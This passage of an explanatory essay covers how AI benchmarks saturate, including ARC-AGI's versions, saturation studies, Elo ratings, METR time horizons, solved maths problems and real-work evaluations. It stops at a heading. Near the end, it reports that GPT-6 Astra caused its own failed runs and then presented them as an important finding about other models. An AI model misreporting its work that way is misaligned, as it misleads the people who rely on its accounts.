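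Under all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong official answer can make a whole family of questions impossible to pass. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes how such errors had hidden real failures on older tests, and proposes carefully checked versions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, reports that many apparent model failures in a pilot came from unclear questions. The test never includes a question solely because models fail it.

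### How long the stricter score can last

Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a public contest, open until 15 December, for new everyday questions that models still get wrong. The winning entries should help shape later versions of the test.

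The remaining weaknesses are also fairly specific. Errors in visual perception account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and they mostly concern position, direction and path, or the number of objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. Higher scores may therefore depend on better vision, but that one improvement could remove most of the failures at once.

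The best model has little room left to improve. Its score of 92.4 per cent is equivalent to failing about ten of the test's 136 families, and with so few families, the margin of error is about four or five points either way. Once several models score above 95 per cent, it will be hard to tell them apart by their scores. Weaker and cheaper models will take longer to reach that point.

SimpleBench, a similar test, has more than 200 text questions meant to be easy for people without special knowledge, and nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on it. Its makers have already crossed out the test's main claim on their website, which was that these people had beaten every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent.

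Requiring more correct answers in a row would lower the scores again, but it would reveal little if the same few families caused nearly all the failures. Very rare errors also take many tries to measure, since most tries succeed and add little information. Kim and colleagues cut the number of tries needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on problems where a model was likely to fail. Their aim was to estimate how often a model goes wrong, whereas the score on a filtered test measures performance only on the questions that survived the filter.

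## ARC-AGI: a puzzle test in successive versions

ARC-AGI is the closest current counterpart to Arimaa. Most people find its puzzles simple, its designer built it around a stated weakness of machines, and it has a prize with limits on computing. The Arimaa Challenge ended when a program won it, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains ARC-AGI, brings out a new version as machines catch up with the old one. Three versions have appeared since 2019, and the foundation plans a fourth for early 2027. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.)

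### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet designed the test while a researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a single task is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A program's skill may come instead from its programmers' knowledge or from huge amounts of training data. Experimenters can therefore raise a program's skill as much as they like without making it any better at handling something new.

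Sharp's skill at Arimaa, for example, came from years of Wu's work and was little evidence of what else the program could learn. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what a system knows at the start, and experience is the practice it gets. If two systems have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the test demands something that practice did not:

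difficulty = H(test solution, given the practice solution) / H(test solution)

H(test solution) is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can build that solution from the simplest solution that was perfect on the practice tasks. For example, if the test solution takes 1,000 bits and 200 bits are enough to build it from the practice solution, the difficulty is 0.2. A test that only repeats the practice tasks has a difficulty of zero.

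No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job, so nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. As a practical substitute, ARC-AGI uses unfamiliar puzzles that come with a few examples each and require only basic knowledge. Chollet offered his definition as a useful tool and denied that it was the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence means only that.

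### A puzzle worked through

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. People see the colours, while language models usually receive each cell's colour as a number.

The puzzle below is invented and smaller than most. Here 0 is black, 3 green, 4 yellow, 6 magenta and 8 light blue.

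```
         Example 1     Example 2     Test
Input    6 0 0 0       0 0 0 3       0 0 0 0
         0 0 3 3       6 6 0 0       0 8 8 8
         0 0 3 3       6 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
         0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0       4 0 0 0

Output   0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0       ?
         0 0 6 6       3 3 0 0
         0 0 6 6       3 0 0 0
         0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
```

1. In the first example, a green block turns magenta and a single magenta cell disappears. Perhaps green always turns magenta, perhaps the block takes the colour of the top-left corner, or perhaps it takes the colour of the single cell.
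2. In the second example, a magenta shape turns green, and the top-left corner is black. Only the rule about the single cell fits both examples.
3. In the test, the light blue bar therefore turns yellow and the yellow cell disappears.

Neither test colour appears in the examples, so a program that had memorised colour changes would fail. The solver only has to see touching cells as one object and tell a large object from a small one. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only this kind of knowledge, which he considered close to what people are born with.

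ARC-AGI puzzles are hard for machines because they are novel. Each has its own rule, so stored answers are useless, and the two or three examples it comes with are too few for ordinary statistical learning.

### ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024

The foundation's paper on the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also gives the history of the earlier ones. People need about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version. In a 2020 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, 913 teams competed for $20,000, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by program search. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as recolouring or rotating an object, until one combination turned every example input into its output. Program search remained the dominant approach for another three years.

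In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes and a grand prize for reaching 85 per cent. The winners used test-time training, in which a program adjusts its neural network on the puzzle's own examples before answering. They reached 53.5 per cent. (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives 55.5 per cent for the team MindsAI.)

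Test-time training can be very cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that starts untrained. It trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles, but not the test answers.

Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, brought the biggest jump. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. The higher score passed the 85 per cent mark, but o3 could not win the grand prize because entries had to run on little computing and their developers had to publish the code.

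### ARC-AGI-2, 2025 to 2026

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, such as applying two rules in order or working out what a symbol stands for. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles. Each puzzle took them about 300 seconds, ten times as long as in the first version. Leading models scored below 10 percent at first.

The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. The winning team, NVARC from NVIDIA, generated extra puzzles to train on and used test-time training. It solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles at 20 cents each, according to ARC Prize.

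Outside the competition, developers did better with what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a program or an answer, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to improve its next attempt. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for just under $8 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) calls this well above human level, although the foundation says people can solve every puzzle. Both claims can be true, because someone solved each puzzle but an average person does not solve them all.

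A year later, Yi-Chia Chen solved 91.25 per cent of the hidden puzzles and won the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent. The competition limited computing to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). Chen's score is much more convincing than Poetiq's because the puzzles were hidden and spending was limited.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

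The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. The games wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

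The designers wanted to keep out brute force. Apart from easy opening levels, they set out to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also made the score depend on the number of actions:

score for a level = (human baseline / program's actions)²

A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Programs also get a small bonus for beating the baseline. The bonus can make up for weaker results on other levels, but it cannot raise a game's score above the combined share of the levels completed.

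Because of the squaring, a program that gets stuck can outscore one that finishes every level. A program that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified if at least two completed every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among testers who completed it. A typical tester would score below 100 per cent, because about half of those who finish a level need more actions than the median.

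### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

No leading model scored above 0.5 per cent when the games came out. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1 per cent later that spring. The best verified score in July was 7.78 per cent, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September, depending on how the testers connected it to the games.

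That connecting software is called a harness. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the provider adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the history when it is too long to fit. The table gives scores on games that are not public.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
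| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The best runs were expensive. GPT-6 Astra's cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter, or about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Competition entries had to run on much smaller budgets. The best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. Tufa had won an earlier ARC Prize award for a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

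With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a program might need far more exploration than a person to solve a game. Programs that rely on brute force do need it, but ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Like Syed, the foundation had named a feature that it expected to be hard for machines, and its forecast proved wrong within six months.

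### How much of the difficulty lay in the format?

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories, which were also the two main features of the later adapter. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

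The foundation defends the standard harness as an equal test for every company's models and believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That is a fair reason to report the standard score, but a poor reason to treat it as the comparison with people. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. The adapter gives a model a similar memory, while under the standard harness the score depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself.

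The harness explains only part of the later rise to 100 per cent, and better models must account for much of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones, and tripling either score gives 40 per cent or less.

The pictures may also have put language models at a disadvantage. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. People then lost their advantage in efficiency: Google's Gemini needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, and the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23. But text may be harder than pictures for people, so the change could have hindered them as well as helped Gemini. Some of the original puzzles were also too spatial to translate exactly.

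The foundation had argued at launch that neither perception nor the format was holding models back. Its evidence was a variant of one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero unaided and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game, the model scored zero with and without the harness. The 97.1 per cent score shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play at least one game, but the format may still have held it back, because a good harness may work by making up for a bad format.

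### Training on similar puzzles

A test of novelty is less informative if a system has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Developers can produce such puzzles in bulk because a program can check the answers. They have a model invent puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that pass the check, and train the model on the reasoning that led to them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's belief that leading models had trained on enough such material to make the first two versions less informative, whether or not their developers intended it.

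Its best evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but in its reasoning the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the test's colour code. The model had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI data in training. How much this raised its score is unknown, since knowing the colour code does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

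The puzzles were also never entirely new. Vakde points out that the training puzzles for the first version contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles, so only the combinations are unfamiliar. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the hidden games differ more from the public ones. It also refuses to publish official scores on the public games, because a program can get 100 per cent by replaying human moves.

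Several developers have announced scores of 99 or 100 per cent on those public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent with its own agent software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another perfect score, by a system called Tycho, at a cost of $2,986. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model or setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. None of these scores shows how the systems would do on games their developers had never seen.

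### Do the versions measure the same ability?

The first two versions of ARC-AGI probably pose the same kind of puzzle, with harder ones in the second. They share a format, and methods that worked on the first also worked on the second, but less well. Vakde's small network, for example, scored 44 per cent on the first and 7 per cent on the second.

An ARC-AGI score can still reflect a combination of different strengths. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by program search, with no neural network, for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, their program reached 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, more than either scored alone, so the two methods must have solved partly different puzzles.

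ARC-AGI-3 also tests the ability to explore, choose a goal and remember a long series of moves. The foundation acknowledges this change and calls the new target "agentic intelligence". The scores are also not comparable with those from earlier versions. A program that completed every level but took four times as many actions as people would score about 6 per cent, whereas the earlier versions gave full marks for a right answer however long it took to find. The drop from 75 per cent on one version to 0.5 per cent on the next therefore exaggerates how much ability the models lacked.

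None of the versions fully measures intelligence as Chollet defined it. His definition compares skill with experience, including all the practice a system had before the test. The scores for the first two versions count only correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a program makes in a game but not its earlier training. A network trained on about a thousand puzzles could get the same score as a model trained on millions, although the network would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

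*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, raises a broader problem of construct validity, warning that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The move from grids to games partly addresses this, since a system now needs more than skill at grids. But the games are still small, abstract and governed by fixed rules, as the foundation acknowledges.

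### A target that moves on purpose

The foundation openly raises its standard after each success by machines, a practice that critics of AI tests often complain about. It wants to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result.

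This is honest, but it makes the test one-sided, because a low score counts as evidence of a gap while a high score leads to a new test. Zellers and colleagues had accepted a similar arrangement for language tests, but counted a task as solved once nobody could build a version that models fail. The same condition would make the foundation's view testable, because new versions of ARC-AGI should become harder to build as the gap closes.

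There are some signs that the newer versions are harder for people. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people ten times as long as the first ones did, and a game could be included in ARC-AGI-3 even if eight of its ten testers had failed to finish it. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones, and most people do not find creating new ideas easy. If the foundation can no longer find tasks that are simple for ordinary people and hard for machines, the original gap will have closed, regardless of how machines score on ARC-AGI-4.

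The foundation also argues that each version's defeat is informative, and the case is strongest for the first. Between 2019 and 2024 language models grew much larger and their scores on other benchmarks rose, but they continued to do badly on ARC-AGI-1 until reasoning models appeared. Models without that kind of reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 therefore separated reasoning models from other language models more clearly than other tests of the time did. Sharp's victory at Arimaa showed no such division, because Sharp was a better program of a familiar kind.

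The third version's defeat is harder to interpret because two changes raised scores within months of each other. The models improved, and testers began letting them keep their reasoning.

### Comparison with Arimaa

| | Arimaa | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Named feature | Thousands of moves a turn and slow play | Unfamiliar rules, which the solver must learn from a few examples or by exploring |
| Hardware limits | A computer costing about $1,000 | About $50 for 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 competition; AI companies can spend thousands on other runs |
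| Secrecy | None in the rules; the defenders chose their own moves | Hidden puzzles and games |
| Attackers | A handful of developers, mostly in their spare time | 8,466 teams in the 2026 competitions, and the largest AI companies |
| Prize | $10,000 to $17,500 | A pool of $2 million in 2026 |
| After a win | The Challenge ended | The foundation moves on to a new version |

The number of developers trying to beat each test matters most when comparing how long the tests lasted. Arimaa lasted more than 12 years and ARC-AGI-3 about six months, but the companies that beat ARC-AGI-3 had far more resources than any Arimaa developer.

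In Arimaa, human defenders could respond to a program in ways its author had not prepared for. Keeping the puzzles secret also gives programs situations their developers have not prepared for, but only until the developers learn what hidden games tend to look like. That is one reason the foundation needs new versions, whereas Syed could have kept the same rules and let people look for Sharp's weaknesses.

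## How long benchmarks last, and what prolongs their use

Famous cases such as Arimaa and ARC-AGI can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts. Studies of many benchmarks give a better idea, though they too leave out tests that hardly anyone used.

### Benchmarks up to 2022

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues gathered results from the database Papers With Code for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51 per cent had results from three or more dates. Many benchmarks therefore seem to have fallen out of use before any model saturated them, although the database did not record every result.

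Ott and colleagues took 654 benchmarks that each had at least five successive record scores over at least a year, and sorted the curves of those scores by shape. There were 1,079 curves because some benchmarks use more than one scoring measure.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

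A plateau can mean that models have reached the highest possible score, that progress has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues did not know the highest possible score for most benchmarks, so they measured progress relative to the best result on record. By that measure, a benchmark that researchers abandoned at 60 per cent can look the same as one that models solved.

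Benchmarks whose scores jumped after a plateau show that a test can be judged too early. In Arimaa's matches, the programs won one to three games a year for six years, then seven in 2015. A benchmark looks durable during such a plateau, and the scores don't show when it will end.

### A snapshot of 60 language benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* covers 60 text benchmarks, which its researchers found mainly in AI companies' reports from 2022 to 2025 and in widely cited papers. They measured saturation by comparing the best model's score with the fifth-best:

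*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise in the scores, and close to 0 when the gap is large. In the study, a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth-best scores 88. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the study calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, here 100. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 0.044. *R* is 0.02/0.044, or 0.45, and the index is 0.82, so the test counts as saturated. If the fifth model had scored 80 per cent, the index would have been 0.02.

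By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. That count depends heavily on the square root. If the formula used all 10,000 questions instead, the index in the example would be almost zero. When the researchers tried other settings, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18 to 48 per cent of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all scored about 40 per cent would therefore count as saturating the test, so some of the 29 benchmarks may only have stagnated.

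Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks seem to lose their value within two years, but these figures don't give a typical lifetime. To calculate one, researchers would have to follow each benchmark from release to saturation. The sample probably understates the effect of age, because it included only benchmarks with up-to-date scores, and developers tend to stop reporting results on old tests that their models have mastered.

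### Design choices and longer use

The study also checked whether common design choices went with less saturation.

| Design choice | Benchmarks compared | Link with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Open answers | 31 open, 28 with fixed choices | No meaningful difference |
| Questions that don't follow a template | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference |
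| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Less saturation, but the multilingual tests were 16 months younger on average |
| Expert authors | Expert-written against crowdsourced and synthetic | Less saturation than crowdsourced tests, which were older on average |
| More questions | All 60 | Less saturation |

The result for secret questions is very weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. If two of four private benchmarks were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. A held-out test set, whose questions stay secret, still prevents developers from training on the answers, though models can become good at that kind of question anyway.

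The evidence that expert authorship prolongs a benchmark's use is better but still uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, expert curation affects resistance to saturation, but according to the main text, differences in the benchmarks' ages complicate the comparison. Experts may also write harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result.

The formula itself produces part of the link with size. If the top scores are 90 and 88 per cent, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 questions and 0.82 for one of 10,000. A larger test does have an advantage, because it can detect smaller differences between models. But adding more questions of the same kind does not make a test harder, so models would be able to answer nearly all of them just as soon.

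Correlations like these cannot show how a test would have fared if its designer had built it differently. For example, benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated, but they were also 21 months older on average. The faults may have helped models score well, or critics may have had longer to find them. The study also did not compare tests built around a feature that is hard for machines with other tests, so it gives no direct evidence about Syed's strategy.

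Another way to prolong a test's use is to start with very low scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent at release. It also cites Ofir Press, who created the programming test SWE-bench and suggests questions so hard that models three times better would still score zero. However, ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about six months even though its scores started near zero. A test on which every model scores zero also cannot be used to compare models.

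### Replacing the questions

If models have mastered a set of questions or seen the answers, the designer can write new ones. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents use a computer's command line, shows how much this can help. Cognition sells AI coding tools, and SWE-2 is its own model. The company's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the following scores for an old and a new version of the benchmark.

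| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of these models grew from less than five points to almost 38. SWE-2 fell from first place to fourth. The models were the same in both columns, so the old version had obscured large differences between them.

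New questions can also show that models did well only on the old ones. The data company Mercor wrote additional tasks for GDPval, a public test of professional work in 44 occupations, and kept them secret. Five leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extended test. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public tasks but highest on the extended test.

The lower scores might mean that developers had tuned their models to the public tasks, or that Mercor's tasks were harder. The change in the models' ranking is somewhat better evidence of tuning, because the ranking would have stayed the same if the new tasks were equally harder for every model. But the ranking may also have changed because the new tasks suited some models better than others.

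Replacing a benchmark requires writing new questions and interrupts the record of progress. A score of 58 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4 does not show a decline from 90 per cent on version 2.1, because the two versions are different tests. Researchers can connect the versions by testing some models on both. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

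A combined scale loses detail, however. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

### Head-to-head ratings

A rating based on comparisons has no maximum. On the website LMArena, people give the same request to two models, see the answers without the models' names, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like Elo. If a new model wins most of its comparisons against the leader, its rating can exceed all earlier ones.

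Models can become indistinguishable even on a benchmark with no maximum score. According to the marketing-software company Improvado, Fable 5.1 was first on LMArena's ranking of AI agents in September 2026, but the margins of error at the top overlapped. The top models may have been equally good, or the requests may have been too easy to show the difference.

Small differences also take many votes to detect. A lead of 10 Elo points means winning about 51.4 per cent of comparisons. To get a margin of error no larger than about 1.4 percentage points, the site would need about 4,600 votes between the two models, ignoring ties.

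These ratings measure what voters prefer, which may not be what is correct. Someone who can't check a long proof may vote for the one that reads better. A single rating can also hide that a strong system reliably loses to a particular opponent, as KataGo's attacker showed in Go.

### Task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a scale in 2025 based on how long tasks take people. Researchers first time skilled people on a range of tasks, then have a model try the same ones. They fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls its time horizon. If the horizon is *h*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

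P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and *k* equal to 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks but only 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon can keep growing as models master the short tasks, whereas a percentage score would have flattened out.

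The scale has no upper limit, but any particular set of tasks covers only part of it. Once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on guesses about tasks that nobody has tested. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. If three people each attempted 20 tasks that took a month, the timings alone would take five years of work.

A model's horizon could also vary greatly depending on whom the researchers timed, because an employee who knows a program's code may fix a fault in an hour when an equally skilled newcomer needs a day. Arimaa's human baseline had a similar weakness.

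### Unsolved problems

Mathematicians have a supply of unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised the answers, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. People can also check a proof they could not have found themselves.

Such problems remain useful after tests with known answers have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

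In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The work took 88 hours and involved thousands of agents, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models process (홍 (2026), in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*).

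Solving a previously unsolved problem is strong evidence of what a system can do, but it would be hard to build a regular benchmark from such results. Once someone publishes a solution, nobody can use the problem again as an unsolved one. Problems also differ so much in difficulty that solving three is not necessarily better than solving one. If companies announce only their successes, outsiders can't tell whether a system solved one problem out of two or one out of two hundred.

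It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution came from the machine. Just before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released results on related equations they had obtained with AI. 홍 reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that had taken them months to develop. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Secrecy can't solve this problem, because useful ideas about an open question normally circulate before anyone answers it.

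### What a solved problem measures

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve important open problems, but objected to companies using these problems as benchmarks. They argued that mathematics also aims at people's "conceptual understanding and insight" (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

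The medallists described solving problems as a tool for reaching this understanding and an indirect measure of it. In *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！*, 刘 (2026) explains their argument that a solution to a famous problem has usually brought a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it from a textbook. A company that rushes to announce an answer may leave out the explanation and the credit to earlier work. The medallists did not oppose all use of AI in mathematics and accepted that it could speed up real exploration (信報's *陶哲軒等25名菲爾茲獎得主發聲明 批AI公司正摧毀數學*).

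This is an argument about construct validity. Famous problems were a good test of understanding while only people attempted them, because people rarely solved one without a new idea that others could learn. But a machine might produce a correct proof that gives mathematicians little insight. Syed and Levesque had similarly relied on what a test measures in people to infer what it would measure in machines.

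The opposing view is that solutions to problems are valuable in themselves. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without understanding the proof that it works, and a correct theorem can support further results even if few people know why it is true. A disproof can save others from years of trying to prove something false. On this view, an AI company that solves a famous problem has done useful work, and calling the solution a proxy undervalues it.

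Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. A correct proof is direct evidence that a system can settle a hard mathematical question, but much weaker evidence that mathematicians have learned anything. Only the second point is a reason against using solved problems to measure progress in mathematics as a whole.

According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, many AI companies also pursue theorems because they believe that automating proof is an important step towards general reasoning. Solving a problem doesn't show that this belief is correct. To test it, researchers would have to check whether systems that improve at proofs also improve at unrelated tasks.

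### Real work

Testing a model on work that people already pay for avoids some of this uncertainty, because doing a job is a better test of whether a model can do it than solving a puzzle that requires a related skill. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and human judges compare the results with work by paid professionals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent.

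Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. In October 2026 the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

That did not mean the models could do 65 per cent of the work. They may have met mostly the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models.

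Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Epoch's combined index of benchmarks would not have shown an employer this difference, because the two models were roughly level on it.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. By October it had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but averages from different rounds may not be comparable as a result. A count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would be a useful addition to the scores.

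The results also come from one employer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall. They chose these fields because they expected the most capable models to matter most there. Their ranking and Epoch's can both be correct, because a model's usefulness depends on the job.

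### From passing tests to mergeable code

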